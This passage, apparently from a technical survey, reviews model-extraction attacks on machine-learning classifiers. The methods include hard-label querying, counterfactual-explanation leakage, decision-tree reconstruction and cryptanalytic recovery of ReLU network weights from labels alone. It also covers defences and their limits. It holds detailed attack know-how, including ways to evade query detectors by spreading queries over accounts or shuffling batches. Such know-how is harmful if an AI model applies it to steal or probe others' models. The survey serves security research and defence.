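Thesia and Suthar say that the victim returned only its top label. However, their search maximises the entropy of the victim's output, which is always zero for a hard label, so the attack as they describe it needs probabilities. Unlike the other attacks, it also relies on real data, because it uses Stable Diffusion, which was trained on real images.

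### What a label on a meaningless image is worth

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their images, like those of earlier methods, "lack any semantic information". Unlike Lang and Baum's human labellers, a deployed network labels such images anyway, but its labels may reveal very little about how it classifies real images. For example, Moshruba and Parsa's copy of a photograph classifier agreed with its victim much more often on noise than on photographs.

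In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) use a boundary in the plane to explain the problem. The boundary is the line y = αx, and real inputs have x between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, an attacker can find α from any two boundary points, even if both are off-distribution. If the boundary follows a different line below 20 and another above 80, an attacker who doesn't know which range matters has to estimate five numbers instead of one, even though the boundary between 20 and 80 is the same. With two different lines on each side, the attacker has to estimate nine.

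A halfspace has the same boundary everywhere, so queries far from the data work well, but a deep network can behave almost independently in different regions. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has about a one in ten million chance of passing their test for resemblance to CIFAR-10 data.

They then measured how much attackers gain from real data. With 10% of the victim's training images (5,000 photographs), a copy reached 79.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 95.5%. With half of the images, it reached 92.1%. Adding other images improved the copy a lot when the attacker had 1% of the training data, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of it.

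Real images also make the victim less useful to the attacker. Copies trained on the victim's probabilities, on its hard labels and on the true labels were almost equally accurate. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim only provides labels to an attacker with enough real data, and that other sources of labels may be cheaper.

They estimate that paying people to label CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. By the same calculation, Biton Dor and Mirsky's 820,000 queries break even at about $0.003 each. Those queries would have cost $82 at Amazon's 2016 price, but about $3,700 at Google's listed price for image predictions, and the copy would still be less accurate than the victim model.

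This is a strong argument against stealing a model to save money when ordinary photographs and labels are easy to get. It is weaker for medical images, which are expensive to collect and label, as Shafran and colleagues acknowledge. It also barely applies to an attacker who wants to evade the victim model, because that attacker needs to know the model's mistakes, which can't be bought from a labelling service.

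### Detecting odd queries and answering them falsely

Synthesised queries can give an attacker away. Thesia and Suthar describe PRADA, a 2019 detector that measures the distances between a user's queries. Ordinary queries produce distances that roughly follow a normal distribution, and the detector flags users whose distances don't. Bisection stands out because each step is half the length of the last, so over ten queries the longest step is 256 times the shortest. Biton Dor and Mirsky note that sending a large number of images that leave the victim uncertain could expose their search, because ordinary users rarely send such images. They suggest spreading the queries over several accounts, but didn't test this.

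The owner can answer suspicious queries falsely instead of blocking them. Shafran and colleagues built a victim model that gives its real answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, it returns an invented answer that stays consistent across similar images, so that the attacker learns a false boundary. Repeating a query or changing it slightly usually won't reveal the true label, as it can when the owner flips labels near the boundary at random.

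The false boundaries worked well against attackers with little real data. On CIFAR-10, the extra synthetic or unrelated images barely helped, and some attackers did worse with them than with their few real images alone. This held even for an attack with 20 million extra queries. The effect was weaker for a language classifier, where sentences from Wikipedia and even strings of random words resembled the real data closely enough to get some true answers. An honest user with an unusual image would also get a false answer without knowing it.

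Attackers can respond by sending natural data. Cheng (2025), in *MISLEADER*, calls the assumption that attackers send off-distribution inputs "increasingly unreliable", partly because modern models train on such varied data that few inputs are clearly outside it. Cheng instead replaces the victim with an ensemble of models trained to be accurate but hard to copy, using altered images during training to imitate an attacker's queries. Shafran and colleagues argue that if the attacker can sample from the right distribution, the owner can't use any such defence to stop the attack without also giving honest users worse answers.

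Each DiMEx image looks natural on its own, so Thesia and Suthar propose checking the sequence of queries as well. Their defence compares the victim's label with those of several smaller models, and flags an image if too few agree. It also tracks how the victim's internal features change from one query to the next. If the changes keep going in a similar direction, the user is probably searching for something. They report that the defence cuts the attack's success rate to 21.6%.

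They expect the similarity between successive changes to be about zero for ordinary users, but for independent queries it should be about −0.5, because each query is the end of one change and the start of the next. This makes a steady search easier to spot than they suggest. However, an attacker who prepares queries in batches, as the evolutionary search does, can send each batch in random order and look much more like an ordinary user.

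A fair test of a detector should therefore include attackers who try to hide. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), which covers queries to language models, mixes attack queries with normal ones in varying proportions and tests attackers who adapt. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) calibrates each detector on ordinary queries before testing it on separate batches of ordinary and attack queries. Both papers classify groups of queries, which is easier than deciding whether a single query is part of an attack.

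### Explanations that give away the boundary

Some services return boundary points without any search. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the application would have succeeded with $10,000 more in income. The closest counterfactual is the nearest input with the other label, so it lies on the boundary or just across it.

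For a halfspace, one such answer can be enough to recover the boundary. Take the earlier victim with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.5. If the attacker queries (0, 0), the closest counterfactual is (0.3, 0.4). The line between these points is perpendicular to the boundary, so dividing (0.3, 0.4) by its length of 0.5 gives w, and b follows because (0.3, 0.4) is on the boundary. Two rounds of bisection took 23 queries to find the same boundary.

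Lenders usually explain only rejections, so the attacker first has to find an input that the victim rejects.

Most attackers don't know that the boundary is flat, so they train a copy. If they treat each counterfactual as an ordinary accepted input, the copy's boundary shifts away from the victim's. Suppose the victim accepts numbers from 0.637 upward, the highest rejected number the attacker has seen is 0.5, and every counterfactual is 0.637. Training tends to place the copy's boundary well away from the examples on both sides, perhaps around 0.57. The copy then accepts numbers between 0.57 and 0.637 that the victim rejects. If the service also gave counterfactuals for accepted inputs, the attacker would have points just below 0.637, and the error would mostly disappear.

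Dissanayake and Dutta correct the shift by changing how the copy learns from counterfactuals. Training pushes a counterfactual's score up towards 0.5 if the copy scores it lower, and leaves higher scores alone. A simpler rule that forces every counterfactual's score to exactly 0.5 did worse in their tests. It also fits real services poorly, because they often return counterfactuals that lie some way inside the accepted region.

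They tested the correction on four small networks trained on income, criminal-justice and credit data, using 400 queries each. When the copy had the same architecture as the victim, agreement on real test data rose from 89–92% to 94–99%. Agreement on random inputs rose less on three of the four data sets. With one generator that produces realistic counterfactuals far from the boundary, the correction raised agreement on real data from 78% to 82% after 200 queries but lowered agreement on random inputs from 85% to 78%.

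Decision trees allow an exact copy. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use the fact that a tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes, since each split compares one feature with a threshold:

1. The attacker queries the centre of a region, starting with the whole input space, and asks for the closest counterfactual inside the region.
2. Any feature that differs between the two points reveals a threshold. The attacker cuts the region there and repeats the process on each part.
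3. If a region contains no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, so that region is finished.

In their example, the centre is (0.5, 0.5) and the closest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the tree must have a split at x₂ = 0.4. When no regions are left, the copy matches the victim on every input, including any small islands that bisection could easily miss. The method also works on random forests, which combine many trees.

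To judge its efficiency, Khouna and colleagues borrow competitive analysis from the study of robots that map unknown buildings. They compare the attack with an imaginary attacker who already knows the tree and only has to verify it. For n thresholds spread over m features, the attack needs at most

(2(1 + n/m)^m − 1)/(2n + 1)

times as many queries. With ten thresholds on two features, the ratio is at most 3.4. With one threshold on each of ten features, it can reach 97. No other method that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a lower ratio. In their experiments the attack still used far fewer queries than Tramèr and colleagues' attack with leaf identifiers.

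The method requires a lot from the service, which must return the closest counterfactual within any region the attacker names. Older attacks require less because they train a copy on whatever counterfactuals they get. Khouna and colleagues found that these attacks did better with varied counterfactuals than with the closest ones. Pei and colleagues likewise found that variety mattered more than closeness to the boundary for images.

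### Using the copy to identify training data

A good copy can also save queries in a later attack, such as membership inference. With hard labels, an attacker can test whether a record was in the victim's training data by measuring its distance from the boundary, but a leading method takes about 10,000 queries per record. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) extracts a copy first and measures the distances on that, so testing further records requires no more queries to the victim.

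The attacker starts with a set of records about a tenth the size of the victim's training set, and makes new ones by randomly changing some of their features. The attacker picks records the copy is uncertain about, keeps a varied selection, and sends the victim those closest to the copy's worst mistakes. It then retrains the copy and repeats.

| Data | Queries | Agreement | Membership accuracy using the copy | Membership accuracy using the victim |
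|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% | 88.7% |
| Purchases | 1 million | 96.2% | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Texas hospital records | 1 million | 88.6% | 76.6% | 81.0% |

The direct attack takes 10,000 queries per record, so it would use as many queries as extraction after ten location records or 100 of the others. Extraction saves queries only for someone checking more records than that. The copy also has to be fairly accurate. With 100,000 queries on the purchase data, agreement was 72.7% and membership accuracy was only 68.0%.

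The victims were also easy targets. Each had a single hidden layer, and Oksuz and colleagues deliberately let them memorise their training data, which makes membership much easier to detect. On the location data, they tested a defence that adds noise during training. At its strongest setting, the defence reduced the accuracy of inferring membership with the copy from 88% to 72%, while the victim's accuracy on new data fell by less than one percentage point.

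## 2020 to 2026: recovering a network's weights from labels alone

A copy trained on labelled samples only approximates the victim. Other attacks compute the victim's own weights, as Baum and Lang did for networks of halfspaces. Cryptographers took up this problem in 2020 because a neural network resembles a block cipher, a standard type of encryption algorithm. Both alternate linear steps, which contain the secret numbers, with simple, publicly known nonlinear steps. An attacker can try to work out a network's weights much as they would a cipher's key, by choosing inputs and studying the outputs.

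### Where the boundary bends

These attacks target networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, ⟨w, x⟩ + b. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The flat surface where the sum is zero, and where the neuron switches, is its hidden plane. As long as no neuron switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so its decision boundary is flat. The boundary bends where it crosses a hidden plane.

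For example, suppose a victim has two inputs and three hidden neurons,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2), h₂ = ReLU(x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₂),

and returns +1 if h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is more than 1.5. Its boundary has five flat pieces:

| Piece of the boundary | Neurons that are on | Normal vector |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ below −1 | 3 | (0, 1) |
| x₁ from −1 to 0 | 1 and 3 | (1, 3) |
| x₁ from 0 to 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | (2, 3) |
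| x₁ from 1 to 1.5 | 2 and 3 | (1, 1) |
| x₁ = 1.5, x₂ below 0 | 2 | (1, 0) |

Each normal vector is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. Neuron 1 switches at two of the bends, (−1, 1.5) and (1, 0.5). Both times the normal changes by (1, 2), which is neuron 1's weight vector.

An attacker who sees only labels can't subtract one normal from the other, because labels reveal a normal's direction but not its length. The normal (1, 1) could equally be (2, 2), and subtracting (2, 2) from (2, 3) gives (0, 1) instead of (1, 2). But if the attacker knows that both bends belong to the same neuron, the line through them is that neuron's hidden plane. Its normal, (1, 2), gives the neuron's weights up to scale.

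The unknown scale does no harm, because doubling a neuron's weights and bias and halving the next layer's weight on that neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026), which defeats a defence against these attacks, describes the same correction. The sign does matter, because ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) has the same hidden plane as neuron 1 but is on where neuron 1 is off.

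Baum and Lang had an easier task because every point on their networks' decision boundaries lay on a hidden unit's plane. In a ReLU network, only the points where the boundary bends lie on such a plane, and they make up a vanishingly small part of the boundary.

With more inputs, two flat pieces meet along a crease instead of at a point. In three dimensions the crease is a line. The hidden plane contains this line but could be tilted at any angle around it, and a second crease from the same neuron fixes the angle. The creases also show which bends belong together, because two unrelated lines in three dimensions almost never lie in one plane. (With two inputs, any two bends lie on some line, so the attacker would need a third to check.)

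### Attacks that use the raw output

The first of these attacks, from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020), needed the victim's raw output, the numbers that a network computes before it picks a label. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find places where the output stops being linear (*A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, 2020). These places are on hidden planes and need not be near the decision boundary.

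In the example, suppose the attacker can see the value of h₁ + h₂ + h₃ and moves to the right along x₂ = 0.5. The slope is 1 until x₁ = 1 and 2 after that, so it jumps by 1. If the attacker moves upward through the same point, the slope jumps by 2. These two jumps are neuron 1's weights, (1, 2). A neuron with weights (−1, −2) switching off there would produce the same jumps, so the attacker still doesn't know the sign of the weights.

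The 2020 attack extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the victim's by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003, on any input. In general, though, the attack had to search every combination of signs, which is impossible for large networks. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) avoided this search by checking on which side of the hidden plane the raw output tends to change faster. Its method extends to other activation functions with sharp bends, but not to smooth ones such as the sigmoid, which have no switching point.

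Services rarely return raw outputs. According to *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, the researchers who developed the earlier attacks regarded returning only hard labels as a defence.

### The first attack with labels alone

*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction*, presented at the Asiacrypt conference in 2024, showed that this defence could fail. The attacker finds boundary points by bisecting along random lines to a chosen precision ε, then uses them to work out the orientation of many flat pieces of the boundary, each of which corresponds to one combination of neurons being on or off. For a network with n neurons, n + 1 suitable combinations are enough to recover all the weights.

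The attacker can't see which combination produced a given piece, and n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. With d inputs, the attack needs on the order of d·2ⁿ·log₂(1/ε) queries. The number of computation steps grows even faster, to about n·2^(n² + n + k) with k hidden layers, partly because the attacker has to guess the signs. Two hidden layers with four neurons in total take about 17 million steps, but with ten neurons they would take about 5 × 10³⁴.

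The largest victim networks in the experiments had about 100,000 parameters but at most four hidden neurons, so nearly all the parameters were weights on the inputs. The attack also worked only on classifiers with two classes.

### Collecting bends and grouping them by neuron

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a much faster method, which they presented at Eurocrypt in 2025. It handles any number of classes, and both its queries and its computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. The attacker collects bends as follows:

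1. It takes two random inputs with different labels and bisects between them to find a boundary point.
2. It moves a short way in a random direction and bisects again, which gives a second point on the same flat piece.
3. It continues in a straight line through the two points. As long as the piece stays flat, the line stays on the boundary. When the line leaves the boundary, the attacker has passed a bend.
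4. It finds the boundary again on the far side of the bend.
5. It measures the normal vector on each side, using the repeated binary searches described earlier for a halfspace.

The attacker then compares bends in pairs. If two bends fit in one plane, they probably belong to the same first-layer neuron, and the attacker can use them to compute its weights up to scale and sign. Bends that match no others probably come from deeper layers.

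The second layer's hidden planes are flat in the space of the first layer's outputs, but in the input space they bend wherever a first-layer neuron switches. Once the attacker knows the first layer, it can calculate that layer's outputs at every remaining bend and use the same method on the second layer, then the third, and so on.

Recovering deeper layers takes more bends, because when a first-layer neuron is off, it outputs zero and the weights attached to it have no effect. If each neuron were off half the time at random, ten bends would usually be enough to recover every weight of a neuron with 256 inputs. Real neurons are less evenly split between on and off, and some are almost never on. In experiments by Carlini and colleagues, a few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but later layers could need millions.

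### Finding signs by walking along the boundary

A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ possible combinations of signs, so Carlini and colleagues determine each sign separately by measuring distances. From a point where the neuron bends the decision boundary, the attacker follows the boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer bends it again. The neuron is more likely to be active on the side where this distance is shorter.

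Suppose the attacker moves in the direction that changes the neuron's sum fastest. If the layer has d neurons with unrelated weights, then when this sum changes by ε, each of the others changes by about ε/√d. Together, the other neurons' changes form a vector of length about ε. Only these changes can reach the next layer on the off side, but on the on side the neuron's own change reaches it too, which makes the length about √2·ε. Later neurons should therefore change about 1.4 times as fast on the on side and switch sooner. The measured ratio was about 1.2.

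This is only a tendency, so the attacker repeats the test at many bends and takes a majority vote. If the test is right every time, about ten bends give 99% confidence. If it is right only 55% of the time, the attacker needs about 1,000.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies small colour photographs and has 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the weights to at least 18 bits of precision in most cases, and got every sign right. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5.

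But they took several shortcuts that a real attacker couldn't. They computed the normals from the victim's internals instead of by bisection, assumed they knew all earlier layers perfectly, and left out the time needed to group the bends. Measuring two normals at each of a million bends, with 40 queries per search, would take about 250 billion queries. The experiment is good evidence that the individual steps work, but not that an outsider could carry them out.

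They later added a full label-only attack on a network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out that this network had never been trained. Its weight vectors were at right angles to each other and each neuron was on about half the time, which made the signs unusually easy to find.

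### How precision limits the attack

Every later stage of the attack depends on how precisely bisection locates the boundary. The attacker estimates each ratio between two components of a normal vector by taking a small step away from the boundary and searching back to it. If the step has length α and the search is off by δ, the ratio is off by δ/α. The attacker can't reduce this error by making α large, because the step would then go past the next bend in the boundary.

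If α is 0.001 and the attacker wants the ratio accurate to a billionth, the search must locate the boundary to within 10⁻¹², which takes about 40 halvings of a gap of 1. Standard 64-bit numbers allow about 52 halvings, but the 32-bit numbers common in machine learning allow only about 23, which would leave an error of about 0.0001 in the ratio. If the victim uses 32-bit numbers, the attacker can't remove this error by doing its own arithmetic more precisely.

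Errors also carry over between layers, because the attacker uses its estimate of each layer to interpret the bends of the next. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked a digit classifier from outside and measured the largest weight error in each layer. It was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the first layer, 4 × 10⁻¹³ in the second and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in the third, nearly 300 times as large as in the first. These errors are tiny, but the same growth would be a serious problem in a network with dozens of layers.

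### Neurons that never switch

In October 2025, Ito, Miura and Todo argued in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the attack needs bends from every neuron, but that some neurons almost never switch between on and off. They call a neuron dead if it is always or almost always off, and persistent if it is always or almost always on.

They trained 20-layer networks on handwritten digits and on clothing images, and fed them random noise. In each layer, they looked for the neuron that was closest to being always on or always off. The probability that this neuron was in its rarer state fell exponentially with depth. They also found that the number of bends from a neuron is roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is on. A neuron that is off once in a million inputs would therefore produce about 1/250,000 as many bends as one that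 is off half the time. The number of queries needed therefore grows exponentially with depth, and no number of queries is enough to recover a neuron that never switches.

An attacker can leave out a dead neuron, because its output is zero, but not a persistent neuron, because its output affects everything after it. Ito and colleagues left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Collecting more bends reduced the errors in the weights at first, but then the errors levelled off. The remaining errors were smaller in wider networks. On digits, quadrupling the width roughly halved the error in the direction of the weights, but an attacker can't control the victim's width.

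The same paper offers a solution, called cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron behaves like a plain weighted sum, so the attacker can merge it into the next layer. Suppose h = ReLU(x + 100) and x always lies between −3 and 3. Then h is always x + 100 and never causes a bend. A neuron in the next layer might be

ReLU(2h + 5z − 210) = ReLU(2x + 5z − 10),

where z is the output of another neuron. This neuron does switch, and its bends reveal the weights on x and z up to scale. The attacker can connect x to it directly and never needs to recover h.

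If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker learns only certain combinations of their weights, but these are enough to reproduce the neurons' effect because each neuron acts linearly. In tests on digit classifiers, Ito and colleagues recovered the combined weights of up to 13 persistent neurons almost exactly. The method compares three or four bends at a time instead of two, so finding the initial group takes more computing time.

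The copy is no longer equivalent to the victim on every input, because the two may disagree when a supposedly persistent neuron switches off. With 13 such neurons, each off once in a million inputs, this would affect at most about one input in 77,000, though someone could search for those inputs deliberately. The objection therefore holds against exact extraction, but near-exact extraction may still be possible in polynomial time. Ito and colleagues also stress that both the original attack and their addition assume the attacker can measure bends without numerical error.

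### Grouping bends faster

Even with perfect measurements, sorting the bends by neuron could take far too long. With 100,000 bends there are about five billion pairs, and the original method runs a large matrix calculation on each. Chen, Tang and colleagues estimate that grouping the bends for the first layer of the photograph classifier would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years.

Their paper, from August 2026, replaces the geometric check with a simpler algebraic one. At any bend, the normals on the two sides, when scaled correctly, differ by a multiple of the neuron's weight vector. The four normals at two bends from the same neuron are therefore combinations of only three vectors: one normal from each bend and the shared weight vector. Four normals from unrelated bends are usually independent. The attacker can compare bends using these four vectors, while the older check uses about twice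 as many vectors as the layer has inputs.

An even faster version estimates the neuron's weight vector from each bend separately and groups bends whose estimates are nearly parallel. A single bend isn't enough to determine the exact weights, as the example with two inputs showed, but the estimates are close enough when the layer has many inputs. With 2,000 bends, this took about a minute, while the original method took 847 hours.

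Chen and colleagues then attacked a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 64 neurons, using only labels. They recovered the first layer's weights, apart from the signs, in about three minutes with 21 million queries. The second layer took 4.2 hours and 1.8 billion queries. In the third, they recovered 26 of 64 neurons with 4.9 billion queries.

They also extended the attack to convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so bends from different neurons can help recover the same weights. They recovered both convolutional layers of a max-pooling version of LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, using about 2.1 billion queries and 12.65 hours. Max pooling keeps only the largest output in each patch.

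### Signs without further queries

Walking along the boundary is the hardest part of the attack in practice. A small error in a normal can look like a bend, a long step can skip a real bend, and the attacker has to measure a new normal after each bend caused by an earlier layer. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues replaced the walk with a calculation that uses only the bends already collected.

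The calculation works because the normal includes a multiple of the neuron's weight vector only on the on side. The cosine of the angle between the normal and the weight vector therefore tends to be further from zero on that side. In the example with two inputs, the squared cosine is 0.90 on the off side and 0.98 on the on side at (1, 0.5), and 0.80 and 0.98 at (−1, 1.5). A single bend can give the wrong answer, so the attacker averages the difference between the two sides over many bends.

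In a trained network, many neurons have weights that point in similar directions, which can make the off side's cosine large too. Ito and colleagues correct for this by reducing the influence of directions that many neurons in the layer share. They estimate that about 45 bends per neuron should then be enough for a confident answer.

They tested this on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. With 50 bends per neuron, the method correctly recovered 506 of 510 signs in the second to fifth layers. Boundary walking got only 337 right from the same bends, even with access to the victim's internals. In the fifth layer it got 67 of 126, hardly better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to boundary walking, which was designed to use up to 1,000 bends. But an attacker has to use queries to find each bend, so needing fewer is an advantage. Both methods received exact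 bends and weights, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

An exact check then corrected the four wrong signs. On the side where a neuron is off, the normal must be a combination of the weights of the other neurons that are on. If the attacker can rule out enough of those neurons as off, the rest can't produce every direction, and usually only one of the two normals fits. In this network's first layer, the check works without ruling any out, because the weights of 127 other neurons can't produce every direction in a space of 784 pixels.

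### A complete attack on trained networks

Ito and colleagues then carried out the whole attack using only the labels the victim networks returned. These networks had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and were trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing images (Fashion-MNIST).

Grouping errors became a serious problem in the deeper layers. Bends from the next layer can be mistaken for bends from the current one, and so can a large flat piece of the decision boundary. To test a suspect neuron, the attacker predicts another place where its hidden plane should cross the decision boundary, then queries the victim to see whether the boundary bends there. The attacker also rejects a neuron if its supposed weights match a boundary normal at nearly all of its bends.

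Some weights were also missing because one neuron was off whenever the next one switched. The attacker searches for bends where both are active, or uses cross-layer extraction to find the weight from the following layer.

| Victim | Bends collected | Queries | Hidden neurons recovered | Agreement on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 98.48% |
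| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 93 of 96 | 99.95% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 20,000 | 5.3 billion | 64 of 64 | 100.00% |
| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 400,000 | 106 billion | 95 of 96 | 99.74% |

The four missing neurons were on for at most 1% of noise inputs. When each hidden neuron's weight vector was rescaled to length 1, the largest error in any vector was below 0.00001.

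These networks were very small, with about 14,000 parameters each, but the attack still needed billions of queries. Nearly all of them went into collecting bends, at about 265,000 per bend. At Amazon's 2016 price and 1,000 queries per second, 5.3 billion queries would cost $530,000 and take two months, and 106 billion would cost over $10 million and take more than three years. Moshruba and Parsa trained a fairly faithful copy of a digit classifier with about 1/50,000 as many queries as the smaller of these attacks, so recovering the weights makes sense only for an attacker who needs a nearly exact copy.

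### Random noise and real images

Both the queries and the test inputs in these experiments were essentially noise. This is not a weakness for the queries, because a network uses the same weights to process noise and photographs. An attacker who recovers all the weights from noise can therefore calculate how the network treats photographs too. Shafran and colleagues' warning about off-distribution inputs applies to trained copies, but matters much less when the attacker recovers the weights themselves.

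Noise is a poorer choice for testing the recovered network. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs whose 784 values were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only about a third of these values lie between 0 and 1, the usual range for pixels, so essentially none of the inputs could be an image. High agreement is also easier to achieve if a network gives most noise the same few labels.

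The missing neurons were almost always off for noise, but one of them could be on for many real digits, and the copy would then be wrong on those. For the victims with four hidden layers, where no neuron was missing, the accuracy of the weights is better evidence about real images than the agreement figures are. Even so, one of these copies disagreed with its victim on 1.5% of noise inputs. Ito and colleagues suggest numerical errors and missing neurons as possible causes of disagreement, but of these only numerical errors can apply here. The reported accuracy covers only the weights of the hidden layers, so the biases or the output layer may be less precise. Testing the copies on the standard MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images would show how often they disagree with their victims on real images.

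### What the victim has to allow

The label-only attacks assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each, which an outsider usually wouldn't. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), however, addresses convolutional networks with an unknown architecture. Except in the work on convolutional networks, the attacks also assume that every layer is fully connected, so that each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

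These attacks assume that the victim accepts any real numbers as inputs and processes them with high precision, which is probably their most restrictive assumption in practice. Ordinary image files store each pixel as one of 256 levels, so an attacker can halve a pixel's range only eight times. Measuring a normal vector requires changing individual pixels by far less than one level. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, or rounds its inputs to the same levels, would probably stop these attacks in their current form without affecting honest users who send ordinary images. Services that classify measurements or financial data are more exposed, since they may have good reasons to accept many decimal places.
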